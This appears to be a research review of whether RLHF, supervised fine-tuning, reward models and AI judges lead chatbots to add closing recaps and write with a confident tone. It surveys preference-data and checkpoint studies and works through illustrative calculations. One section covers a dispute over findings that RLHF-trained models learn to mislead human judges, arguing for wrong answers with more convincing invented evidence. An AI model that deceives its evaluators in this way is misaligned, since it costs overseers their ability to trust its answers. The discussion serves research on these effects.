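If raters overlook repetition in confident answers, their labels will penalise it too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters who notice a recap prefer an otherwise identical answer without it in 62% of pairs, while raters who miss it choose each answer equally often. If 60% of raters notice the recap, a well-fitted reward model will subtract about 0.30 from the answer's score. If 10% notice, it will subtract about 0.05. The 60% is close to the ratio of the crowdworkers' repetition rate to the researchers' for answers with no instruction, and the 10% is close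 to the same ratio for authoritative answers.

The table applies the earlier formula, again with β = 0.1 and a reference model that ends 20% of its answers with a recap. In the last column, the recap also makes the answer sound more confident, which adds 0.1 to the reward. That bonus corresponds to raters preferring the more confident answer in just over 52% of comparisons.

| Raters who notice the recap | Share of answers with a recap after training | Same, if the recap also adds 0.1 for confidence |
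|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 13% | 29% |

Training almost eliminates recaps when most raters notice them, even with the bonus for confidence. If few raters notice them, recaps become somewhat rarer without the bonus but more common with it. When raters overlook repetition, the penalty for it can therefore be so small that a slight preference for confident answers outweighs it.

A reward model might also penalise repetition more consistently than its raters do. Raters seem to notice more repetition in cautious answers, and if they penalise it there, the reward model could learn to penalise it in confident answers too. Hosking and colleagues did not train a reward model, so their results do not show whether this happens.

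### Do raters prefer confident answers?

In the experiment with hidden instructions, more assertive answers received higher quality scores. The correlation was 0.68, so differences in assertiveness could account for about 46% of the variation in quality scores. The correlation between complexity and quality was 0.53. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated assertiveness and quality, so the link between them cannot come from individuals who gave one answer high marks for everything.

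The direction of the effect is unclear, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is usually persuasive. The hidden instructions offer some further evidence, because the researchers used them to control which answers would sound confident. The authoritative instruction raised quality scores slightly, while the cautious one produced the lowest scores of all. This suggests that raters dislike timid answers more than they like forceful ones. But the instructions changed the answers' content as well as their tone, so tone alone may not explain the difference in scores.

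Hosking and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. Llama 2 was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality, and the larger Command model was the least assertive. They suggest that RLHF may have raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Llama 2 was the only one of the five models described as trained with RLHF, but it also differed from the larger Command model in developer, training data and size (13 billion parameters against 52 billion). Cohere had trained Command on human preference scores too, though by a different method, so both models had learned from human preferences. A better test would compare Llama 2 with its own base and SFT versions.

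Llama 2's answers were not always confident. When it was asked how to make sloe gin, its answer included a warning that this might be illegal or involve toxic ingredients, and advice against trying without proper knowledge. When it was also told to sound authoritative, its answer included praise for the drink and a promise to guide the reader through the process. Its high assertiveness may therefore partly reflect how strongly it responds to instructions about style.

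Crowdworkers found repetition in 1.3% of Llama 2's answers, the same rate as for the larger Command model and lower than for two of the other models. This gives no sign that RLHF made Llama 2 more repetitive, but the 1.3% figure would be too low if the model's assertive tone hid repetition from the crowdworkers.

### Reward models and confident wording

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to score well on the reward model, whatever raters intend, and several studies have found that reward models give higher scores to confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a benchmark of preference pairs and added a line stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They then compared two copies of an answer that differed only in whether the stated confidence was high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). Reward models consistently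 scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair.

Leng and colleagues also asked four models to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Two had only had SFT, and the other two were the same models after further training on preferences, one by reinforcement learning and one by DPO. The SFT models gave a wide range of confidence scores, while the models trained on preferences gave mostly high ones. The researchers also trained a Llama 3 model using a reward model that favoured high stated confidence. After reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence was a worse guide to whether its answers were right than it had been after SFT. This links a preference in the reward to a change in the trained model, but a number at the end of an answer is very different from a confident writing style.

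In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied wording more directly by giving a reward model questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?", each followed by only the beginning of an answer. On average, plain beginnings scored 4.03, those that stressed certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", scored 0.82, and hedged ones, such as "I think it's", scored −1.86. Zhou and colleagues found that raters in the preference datasets used to train the model were also biased against hedges but did not favour expressions of certainty.

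The reward model's bias looks much stronger than the raters'. If its scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged beginnings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. In the datasets, raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the texts in the datasets also differed in content, while the reward model was given little to score except the hedge.

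People treat plain statements as confident, so a model can sound confident just by leaving out hedges. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants a trivia question and the beginning of a chatbot's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain beginnings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those that stressed certainty, but on hedged beginnings only about 10% of the time.

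The evidence suggests that reward models give higher scores to the flat statements used in declarative emphasis, but it does not show that they do the same for remarks such as "This step matters", which neither hedge a claim nor express certainty about it.

Newer reward models are still biased against hedges. In the experiment by Fein and colleagues, putting a hedge before the correct answer reduced DeBERTa's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points and the four newer models' accuracy by 22.6 to 30.6 points. DeBERTa, which appears to be the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested, had less accuracy to lose because it was often close to guessing. Wrong answers allow a fairer comparison. A reward model with no bias for or against hedges would score the hedged version of a wrong answer higher half the time. DeBERTa scored it higher 27–39% of the time across four benchmarks, while Skywork-Llama-8B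 did so at most 10% of the time. The AllenAI model was an exception on one benchmark, where it scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

Unlike the preference for length, the dislike of hedging has generally persisted and may have grown, perhaps because developers made less effort to remove it. If recaps make answers sound more confident, that may now be a more likely reason than length for recaps to be rewarded. None of these experiments tested whether recaps have this effect. Someone could test it by adding a recap to a finished answer and asking raters how confident each version sounds.

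### A dispute over misleading answers

Researchers disagree about whether RLHF teaches models to sound right without being right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. People who had three minutes to judge each answer approved more of them after RLHF, although the model was correct no more often. They approved 47% of its answers before training with a general reward model and 70% after, on questions that it got wrong both times. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. It also left the passages out of the reward model's input. When they used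 the full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the part of the study with human judges. In a reply in a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues argue that withholding the passage was realistic, because people with little time can't check a long text either.

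The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it may still apply when a reward model cannot check an answer and can respond only to how convincing the answer sounds. The same problem could arise with long answers to open-ended questions, where raters may have neither the time nor the knowledge to check every claim. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence, but they did not measure whether the arguments also became more repetitive.

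## What preference datasets reward and what participants say they want

Several preference datasets used to train reward models are public, and they cover far more subjects than a single experiment could. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of seven of these datasets for features that separate winning answers from losing ones. None of the features found describes recaps, and the results on confidence contradict each other.

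### How the search works

The datasets come from very different people. In LMArena, website users compare answers from two chatbots. The Reddit dataset pairs comments on the same post, and the preferred comment has at least twice as many upvotes as the other. In PRISM, paid participants talked to chatbots about anything they liked, about their values or about controversial subjects. HH-RLHF is an older collection of conversations Anthropic gathered to train helpful and harmless assistants. The study also covers Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tülu 3. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

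The researchers converted both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one from the other. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. GPT-5 then read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described how the two answers differed. A smaller model applied each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if the results matched the feature's values better than chance.

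Finally, a regression estimated how each feature affects an answer's chance of winning when the difference in word count stays the same. Each effect is the gap between two win rates, so a gain of 8 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 54% of the time and the other about 46%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a reward difference of 0.16, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the feature by about five.

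These are correlations, as Movva and colleagues point out, but a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choice. The features also leave out much of what raters respond to. They achieved an average of 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

### Confidence wins in one dataset and loses in another

The table shows the features closest to confidence or its absence.

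| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (points) | Pairs in which the feature occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| LMArena | Cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 22% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
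| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |

People tended to prefer confident responses on Reddit and to reject ones that lacked confidence in HH-RLHF and LMArena, which fits the earlier experiments on assertive and hedged wording. PRISM's participants tended to dislike definitive opinions, but they also disliked uncertainty and refusals to give an opinion, so they did not simply want more hedging. Many of their conversations were about subjects such as abortion and religion, where they preferred a substantive answer in a neutral tone.

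The conflict arises partly because each feature groups different things together. "Water causes rust" and "abortion is wrong" are both stated without qualification, but a rater can welcome the first and resent the second. The HH-RLHF feature also combines expressing doubt with failing to answer, though an answer that admits doubt and then helps might do much better than one that only says it doesn't understand the question.

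Preferences for the same feature can also conflict across datasets. For 10,000 pairs of answers from each dataset, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge which answer showed a given feature more strongly. Flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Developers often combine datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that opposing preferences may then cancel out or affect the model unpredictably.

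The first link therefore needs narrowing, because raters often favour direct answers over evasive ones but don't favour firm opinions everywhere. None of the features describes remarks that stress a point's importance, such as "This step matters", so that part of declarative emphasis remains untested.

### Headings, lists and bold text

Formatting has one of the largest effects on preferences in LMArena. Answers with headings, lists and bold text gain 19 points, winning about 59.5% of the time against less formatted answers of the same length. In Community Alignment, answers in prose instead of lists lose 48 points. Even there, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Training on pooled labels would tend to override this minority's preference.

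A preference for formatting, like a preference for length, could make recaps more common even if raters don't prefer recaps themselves. Suppose that a reference model formats 25% of its answers heavily, and that 50% of these and 10% of its plain answers end with a recap. 20% of all answers would then end with a recap. At β = 0.1, a reward matching the 19-point gain would raise the share of formatted answers from 25% to 94%, and the share of answers with recaps from 20% to 48%, even if raters never noticed the recaps. The starting figures are invented, and nobody has measured whether formatted answers contain more recaps.

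*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that training on preferences relies heavily on presentation. The researchers left Google's Gemma 2 models unchanged and trained a small add-on to strengthen or weaken features inside them, so that the models fitted a dataset of preference pairs better. In the smaller model, switching off the adjustments to style features, such as list formatting and punctuation, raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off those to features related to ethics, safety and honesty raised it only to 2.63. The larger model showed a smaller gap in the same direction. But the preference labels came from ArmoRM, one of the reward models that had favoured AI-written essays, so they reflect human preferences only indirectly.

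### No feature for summaries or repetition

The appendix to *What's In My Human Feedback?* lists 160 features with reliable descriptions. None mentions summaries, conclusions, recaps or repetition.

The nearest feature to a recap is a generic closing question in HH-RLHF, such as "Anything else?", which gains 8 points and occurs in 9% of pairs. An uninformative stock ending can therefore be associated with winning. However, a closing question invites the user to continue, which a recap doesn't, and it suits HH-RLHF's conversations better than an essay. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a wordy, reflective, essay-like answer gains an estimated 10 points over a concise one. Such answers may well contain recaps, but the description doesn't mention them.

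Raters might be indifferent to recaps, or the method might have missed a real preference. An embedding represents meaning, and a recap repeats meaning already in the answer, so adding one probably changes the embedding very little. The limit of 32 features per dataset also leaves some features out. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, the number of distinct, reliably described ones rose from 24 to 72.

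A dataset also cannot measure a preference about something that never differs within a pair. Movva and colleagues separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labels show. If half of all answers end with a recap, and the two answers in a pair are independent, 50% of pairs will contain one answer with a recap and one without. If 95% of answers end with a recap, only 9.5% of pairs will. Raters could then strongly dislike recaps, and the labels would barely show it. Collecting more comparisons from models that already end most answers with a recap would therefore be a slow way to correct the problem.

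When labels do contain a preference, changing them can change the reward model. LMArena's users tended to vote against refusals, even of harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no loss on other tests. This is direct evidence that a reward model learns a particular habit from its raters, though this habit has little to do with recapping.

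### Length and ratings in PRISM

PRISM also lets researchers compare what people reward with what they say they want. Before talking to any chatbot, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. They then opened each conversation with their own prompt and scored the answers of up to four models on a scale from 1 to 100. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 participants.

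They measured twelve features of each answer and used a regression to estimate how each was related to the score among answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. Length had the strongest association. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. The typical gap between a participant's highest and lowest scores in a conversation was 52 points, so length accounts for a modest part of that gap. In later turns, when participants chose between two answers from the same model, longer answers still scored higher, but the association fell to 1.84 points.

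Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. The analysis did not measure how much information each answer contained, so they may have been right.

These answers were very short. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that PRISM's creators told the models to stay under 50 words. The median answer in Chen and colleagues' sample had 57 words, and about 13% of answers stopped mid-sentence at a length limit. There was little room for a recap, and an extra 20 words could easily have been the most useful part. The result therefore shows that people reward length in short answers, which is compatible with the earlier finding that scores rise with length only until repetition becomes a problem.

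The analysis measures repetition only as part of coherence. An answer lost a point for being cut off, for inventing the user's next message, or for repeating more than 10% of its three-word sequences. A recap in different words would have passed the repetition test. More coherent answers scored higher, by 1.58 points per standard deviation. Only 1.8% of answers failed the repetition test and many more were cut off, so this difference mostly reflects the cut-off answers.

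### People who asked for shorter answers

The survey had no question about length, but some participants raised it in written comments after their conversations. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests in these comments, and found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter or more concise answers and 24% for longer or more detailed ones.

For each participant, the researchers took the share of other conversations in which the person asked for shorter answers and subtracted the share in which they asked for longer ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in this net share was associated with a 0.78-point drop in the weight on length, about a seventh of the average weight. The association also appeared when the researchers used only earlier conversations, so the requests could not simply be reactions to the answers being scored.

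Most people who asked for shorter answers probably still rewarded length. Chen and colleagues do not give a separate weight for this group, but their estimates allow a rough calculation. The weight on length falls by 6.16 points as the net share rises from 0 to 1. Someone who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations, and never for longer ones, would have a weight of about 4.3, compared with 5.56 at a net share of 0. Someone who asked in two of five would have a weight of about 3.1. The weight would reach zero only for someone who asked in about nine of ten.

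This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship and relies on rules for detecting requests for shorter answers. When an independent coder checked the rules, 77% of the requests they detected were genuine, but they had detected only an estimated 22% of all such requests, so some people classed as having no complaint had complained.

The participants' broader priorities revealed little about length. People who valued a quality such as factual accuracy also didn't reliably favour answers with more of the wording meant to indicate it, such as numbers and names. But their priorities did match their ratings when Chen and colleagues measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. So the participants didn't necessarily misjudge themselves, and simple counts of words and phrases may be poor measures of what they meant.

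People can still misjudge their own preferences in some settings. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study involving email, found a correlation between stated and actual preferences of 0.11 among people comfortable with AI and −0.55 among those who were not. Asking people whether they want summaries might therefore give a different answer from having them choose between two texts.

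### One answer and the hundredth

A gap between what people request and what they rate highly matters because models are trained on the ratings. Kirk and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model with DPO on the pooled PRISM preferences and invited 530 of the original participants back two years later. After a few minutes of blind conversation with each model, the participants preferred the trained model to the original. The training had also made it wordier and more sycophantic.

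A rating records a person's reaction to one answer or a short conversation, so it does not show how they would feel after seeing the same ending many times. A reader may appreciate a closing summary the first time, stop noticing it by the tenth and find it irritating by the hundredth. The labels may never record this irritation, and a reward model that scores answers one at a time could not represent it even if they did.

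Suppose that a recap's value to a reader falls steadily from 0.5 in the first answer they read to −0.5 in the hundredth, so that its average value is zero. In the earlier example, with β = 0.1, training on that average would leave recaps in 20% of answers, while training on the first reaction alone would raise the share to 97%.

No study found so far tests this argument by measuring how people react to recaps over many answers. One objection is that raters are not always new to a model's habits. If 40 contractors shared the 33,000 sets of answers ranked for InstructGPT, each saw about 800 sets, enough to grow tired of recaps. But a tired rater can penalise a recap only when a competing answer lacks one.

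Repeated exposure changes how people rate other aspects of a chatbot's style. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal for some participants, and colder and more formal for others. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more.

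The researchers conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) also found that, over five days of conversations with 992 people, views of a chatbot's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether it adapted to the user.

Neither experiment varied recaps, and the result of the one on warmth may not extend to them. In that experiment, the difference in engagement shrank over the month, but participants' ratings of helpfulness stayed stable. The appeal of a recap may fade in the same way if raters like it because it makes an answer feel polished, but it may last if they find the recap useful. Regular users might also learn to skip the final paragraph, in which case later recaps would take little of their time.

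## Which training stage changes the writing

Developers usually train a chatbot on human ratings only after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on thousands or even millions of example answers. Some publish a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from each stage. In recent studies of these checkpoints, SFT often changed a model's output more than the preference training that followed. This is the strongest challenge to the claim that RLHF causes recaps. Comparisons of base models with finished chatbots, like the one in *Predicting vs. Acting*, cannot separate the effects of the two stages.

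### The mistake about text-davinci-002

In 2022, people experimenting with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 noticed that its outputs varied little. It sometimes assigned about 99% probability to the exact wording of an open-ended passage, and when asked for a random number, it favoured 97. They called this mode collapse, meaning that a model able to write many different things settles on a few, and many blamed RLHF. OpenAI then disclosed that it had instead trained the model with SFT, using answers written by people and model outputs that raters had scored seven out of seven.

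OpenAI did use RLHF for the next version, text-davinci-003. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that the earlier results did not reproduce in that model and RLHF models sometimes gave more varied outputs than base models. These were early experiments on models whose training OpenAI had described only briefly, but they are evidence against treating uniform output as a sign of RLHF.

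The correction doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause, because raters chose many of the outputs that text-davinci-002 imitated. Suppose a model ends 20% of its outputs with a recap, and these outputs are 1.65 times as likely as the others to get the top mark, which matches the 62% preference in the earlier example. About 29% of the top-rated outputs will then have a recap, and a model that imitates them will write recaps at that rate, the same rate as RLHF produces with β = 1. Ten rounds of rating and imitation, each using the newest model's outputs, would raise the share to 97%, the same as RLHF with β = 0.1.

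A single round of selection therefore passes on a slight preference without magnifying it much. The extreme confidence of text-davinci-002 probably also had another cause. The model may have been trained too many times on the same examples, which can make a model overconfident about their wording whether or not anyone rated them.

### What post-training adds to a model's style

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, measured the combined effect of all the stages after pretraining. They had the base and post-trained versions of several models continue the openings of human-written scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original, and used an AI judge to help remove garbled outputs from the base models.

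Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and only 9.2% of the base models'. For GPTZero, another detector, the figures were 84.5% and 2.9%. Models wrote all of these continuations, so the detectors must have been responding largely to something that post-training adds. In all five genres, the post-trained models' continuations also shared less wording with a large collection of pre-2023 text than the base models' did.

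Part of the gap came from the prompts. The base models received the opening as plain text, while the post-trained models received it in their usual chat format. When the researchers gave three pairs of models the same plain text, the detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher for the post-trained versions.

However, a detector classifies a passage as a whole and does not measure recaps. The result may depend on vocabulary, punctuation or sentence rhythm, so a detector could flag a continuation that never repeats itself and pass a human essay that makes the same point three times.

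To find the stage at which the style appears, Anand and colleagues suppressed a signature of post-training inside each checkpoint and measured how far the detection rate fell. In the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, Pangram's rate fell by 51 points for college essays, 56 for stories and 59 for abstracts. Suppressing the signature in the later checkpoints barely changed the rate, except for news articles, where it fell by 12 points after DPO and 28 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They conclude that SFT introduces the most stable signature, and that later stages contribute more in some genres, especially news and abstracts.

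The evidence for SFT comes almost entirely from Tülu 3. In Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint, suppressing the signature raised Pangram's rate in four of the five genres. The clearest falls came in later checkpoints, including 22 points for abstracts after DPO and 11 points for news in the final model.

A small fall after DPO also doesn't show that DPO added little. Pangram flagged 99% of the final Tülu 3 model's texts, and suppressing the signature lowered this by only 6 points. The style was plainly still there, so suppression must no longer have been removing most of it.

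### How much each stage narrows the answers

Two groups have measured how much variety a model loses at each training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) collected 16 answers to each prompt from checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Their 15 tasks ranged from maths problems to stories, and they mainly measured how much the answers to a prompt differed in meaning. Yang and colleagues measured the average number of plausible next tokens in the older OLMo 2 models, using a single story-writing task.

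| Model | What the researchers measured | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Differences in meaning | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | Differences in meaning | −38% | −23% | −5% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | Plausible next tokens | −42.3% | −20.5% | not reported |
| OLMo 2, 13B | Plausible next tokens | −14.9% | −25.6% | not reported |

The Olmo 3 figures are percentages of the base model's variety. SFT caused the larger loss in three of the four models, and DPO did in the fourth, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues also tested a separate series of models, in which SFT cut the number of plausible next tokens from 4.05 to 2.35. Either DPO or RLHF then cut it to 2.17, so the choice between them made little difference.

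Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data determine which stage loses the variety. Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, learned from examples written by only two other models. Its developers built Olmo 3 Instruct by taking the Think model's SFT checkpoint and training it further on examples from more sources. This second round of SFT restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, so the 38% loss in the table is what remained of a larger one. DPO then removed more variety from the Instruct model, which had more left to lose, than from the Think model.

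Reinforcement learning alone caused little narrowing. The developers of Olmo 3 also trained several models by reinforcement learning from the base model, without SFT or DPO, and these kept 93% of its variety on average. But the rewards were largely for tasks such as maths, code and following instructions, so the result shows little about rewards based on what people like. Those models were also no better than the base model at writing stories. An AI judge preferred their stories only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the final Think and Instruct models.

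Some of the loss of variety is an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes no longer produces a variety of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety among all answers with the variety among correct ones alone. Less variety among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions.

The narrowing mostly affected meaning. On story prompts, the Think model's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it was producing similar stories in different words. Like the anchor spans in Llama 2's answers, this repetition occurs across separate answers, not within a single one.

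Qiu and colleagues studied something closer to recaps, the form of answers, across the training stages of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Many of the features that distinguish the two families, such as headings and stock openings and closings, became pronounced at SFT. During DPO and RLVR, the families' answers grew more alike in meaning but further apart in headings, openings and closings. Preference training therefore continued to change the form of answers. The researchers could not measure how much SFT itself had changed the answers, because the base models needed three example answers to produce usable responses.

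The paper's measure of closings leaves out recaps. An AI model recorded whether each answer ended with a formulaic sign-off or offer, such as "I hope this helps", and was told not to count answers that ended with substantive content. The paper prints a chatbot's answer about path graphs, which are points joined in a line. The answer's section on applications calls them building blocks for more complex structures. Its "Conclusion" repeats that they have a straight-line structure, then calls understanding them "essential" because they form the basis for more intricate graphs. This ending is a recap with some added emphasis, but the model would probably have treated it as substantive content and not counted it.

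### Ratings that act through the example answers

The findings about SFT do not rule out human ratings as a cause, because people no longer write most of the SFT examples. The 2.3 million reasoning examples for Olmo 3 Think came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The 2.2 million examples for Olmo 3 Instruct included text by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI had used human ratings to train its GPT models, so a model that imitates them can pick up habits that raters encouraged, even if nobody rates its answers.

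This could make SFT look responsible for an effect of RLHF. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with RLHF at β = 0.25, and the slight preference from the earlier example raises its share of answers with a recap from 20% to 65%. Another developer then uses the teacher's answers to train a student whose base model also recaps 20% of the time. If the student imitates the teacher well, its share rises to 65% during SFT. Anyone who looked only at the student's checkpoints would attribute the whole rise to SFT.

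If the second developer then trains the student on the same preference at the same β, the share of answers with a recap rises from 65% to 93%. This adds 28 points instead of 45 because fewer answers are left without a recap. Karouzos and colleagues similarly attribute the small effect of DPO on Olmo 3 Think to the model having already lost most of its variety.

However, the teacher also went through SFT, and its own examples may have contained the recaps, which weakens this reply. The reply is weaker still for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers relied heavily on verifiable rewards. Imitating these two models caused the largest loss at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that loss to the similarity of the examples, which would narrow a model's answers however the teachers had been trained.

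A direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on answers from a teacher model's SFT checkpoint and the other on answers the teacher gave to the same prompts after RLHF. If the second copy wrote more recaps, the teacher's preference training would be the likely cause.

The evidence is better that raters favour another habit of chatbots, the overuse of certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. The post-trained version used the verb "underscore" 29 times as often as the base version. To imitate the conditions under which companies often collect ratings, they then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa. Each participant compared pairs of abstracts of about 100 words, both written by Llama, one of which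 contained many more of the overused words. After the researchers excluded careless participants, the rest chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

The proposed explanation requires a slight preference like this one, but this one may be too slight to explain the size of the change. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. Even if "underscore" accounted for the whole difference, training would make the word about 2.6 times as common at β = 0.1 and 11 times as common at β = 0.04. A 29-fold rise would require a β below 0.03. A reward model could have exaggerated the preference, as some did with length, or SFT could have caused part of the increase.

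Juzek and Ward compared only the base and final versions, so they could not separate the effects of SFT from those of DPO. They considered preference training the most plausible cause, partly because nobody had shown that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, leads to the overuse of words. The later checkpoint studies make it less safe to discount instruction tuning.

### Essay conventions in human text

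Recaps could also come from pretraining, since many school essays and how-to pages end with a summary. Post-training might then only have to make the model answer every request in the style of an essay.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that a little help from a post-trained model can be enough to make a base model write in a narrower style. They had the base version of Llama-3-70B write answers, and whenever it was unsure of the next token, a much smaller post-trained model supplied one word. Most of these words came near the beginning. The base model's number of plausible next tokens then fell to levels typical of post-trained models. The researchers suggest that post-training mainly steers a model toward predictable kinds of text it already learned in pretraining. This fits the earlier experiment with metaphors for time. Such text could include essays that end with a summary.

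The detector Pangram flagged few of the base models' continuations, although one of the five genres was the college essay. Learning essay conventions evidently does not make a base model write like a chatbot when it continues a person's text. A later training stage must make the model use these conventions more often, or use them in answers to requests where a person would not.

These conventions may also affect later training stages through the people involved. Contractors who write example answers and raters both learned to write at school. Someone whose teachers took off marks for a missing conclusion might add one to an example answer, or prefer an answer that has one. The convention and the rating would then both be causes, so finding recaps in human essays would not rule out RLHF.

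Repetition can be a convention in other genres too. In a news continuation printed by Anand and colleagues, a post-trained Qwen model wrote a headline about the president's State of the Union address and the Republican response, then reported both again in the opening sentences. News writers routinely do this because some readers see only the headline, so the example is weak evidence about the effects of post-training.

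### AI judges in place of human raters

Preference training no longer depends entirely on people. A GPT model labelled some of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, so human ratings alone can't explain the 23% loss at DPO. If AI judges rate recaps higher than people do, their labels could encourage recaps where human ratings would not have.

AI judges differ from people in ways that might matter. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compares the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with existing human choices on about 27,700 pairs of answers from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment. The AI judges agreed with people on roughly 70% of the pairs. To explain the disagreements, the researchers used the same kind of automated search that Movva and colleagues had applied to human preferences.

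All three AI judges tended to favour answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned toward answers that were flexible or accepted uncertainty. This may help explain confident prose, but an answer can be concrete without being emphatic, as in "Bake the pan at 230°C for an hour".

The judges' length preferences may be more relevant to recaps. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on answers to Reddit questions about academic life. Reddit users tended to prefer concise, informal answers, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. Across this set and another on legal advice, they agreed only about 30% of the time, less often than chance. Some disagreement is expected because Reddit users also upvote jokes and shared experience. Even so, a model trained on GPT-5.1's choices would learn to write longer answers than these readers wanted.

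A judge may also favour text like its own. GPT-5.1 chose answers by OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. A preference for familiar prose can't be the whole reason, because in about a quarter of the cases where it chose an OpenAI answer and people did not, the answers differed in whether they refused an inappropriate request. If the preference does exist, a model that often recaps would give higher marks to answers with recaps, and developers could entrench the habit by using those marks to train its successor.

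The differences that Wedgwood and colleagues discuss do not concern recaps. AI judges also learned some of their preferences from human ratings, so their influence is hard to separate from that of people. A researcher could have people and AI judges compare long answers with and without their closing summaries. If only the AI judges preferred the answers with summaries, human ratings would be a less likely source of them in models trained on AI labels.

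### Counting recaps at each checkpoint

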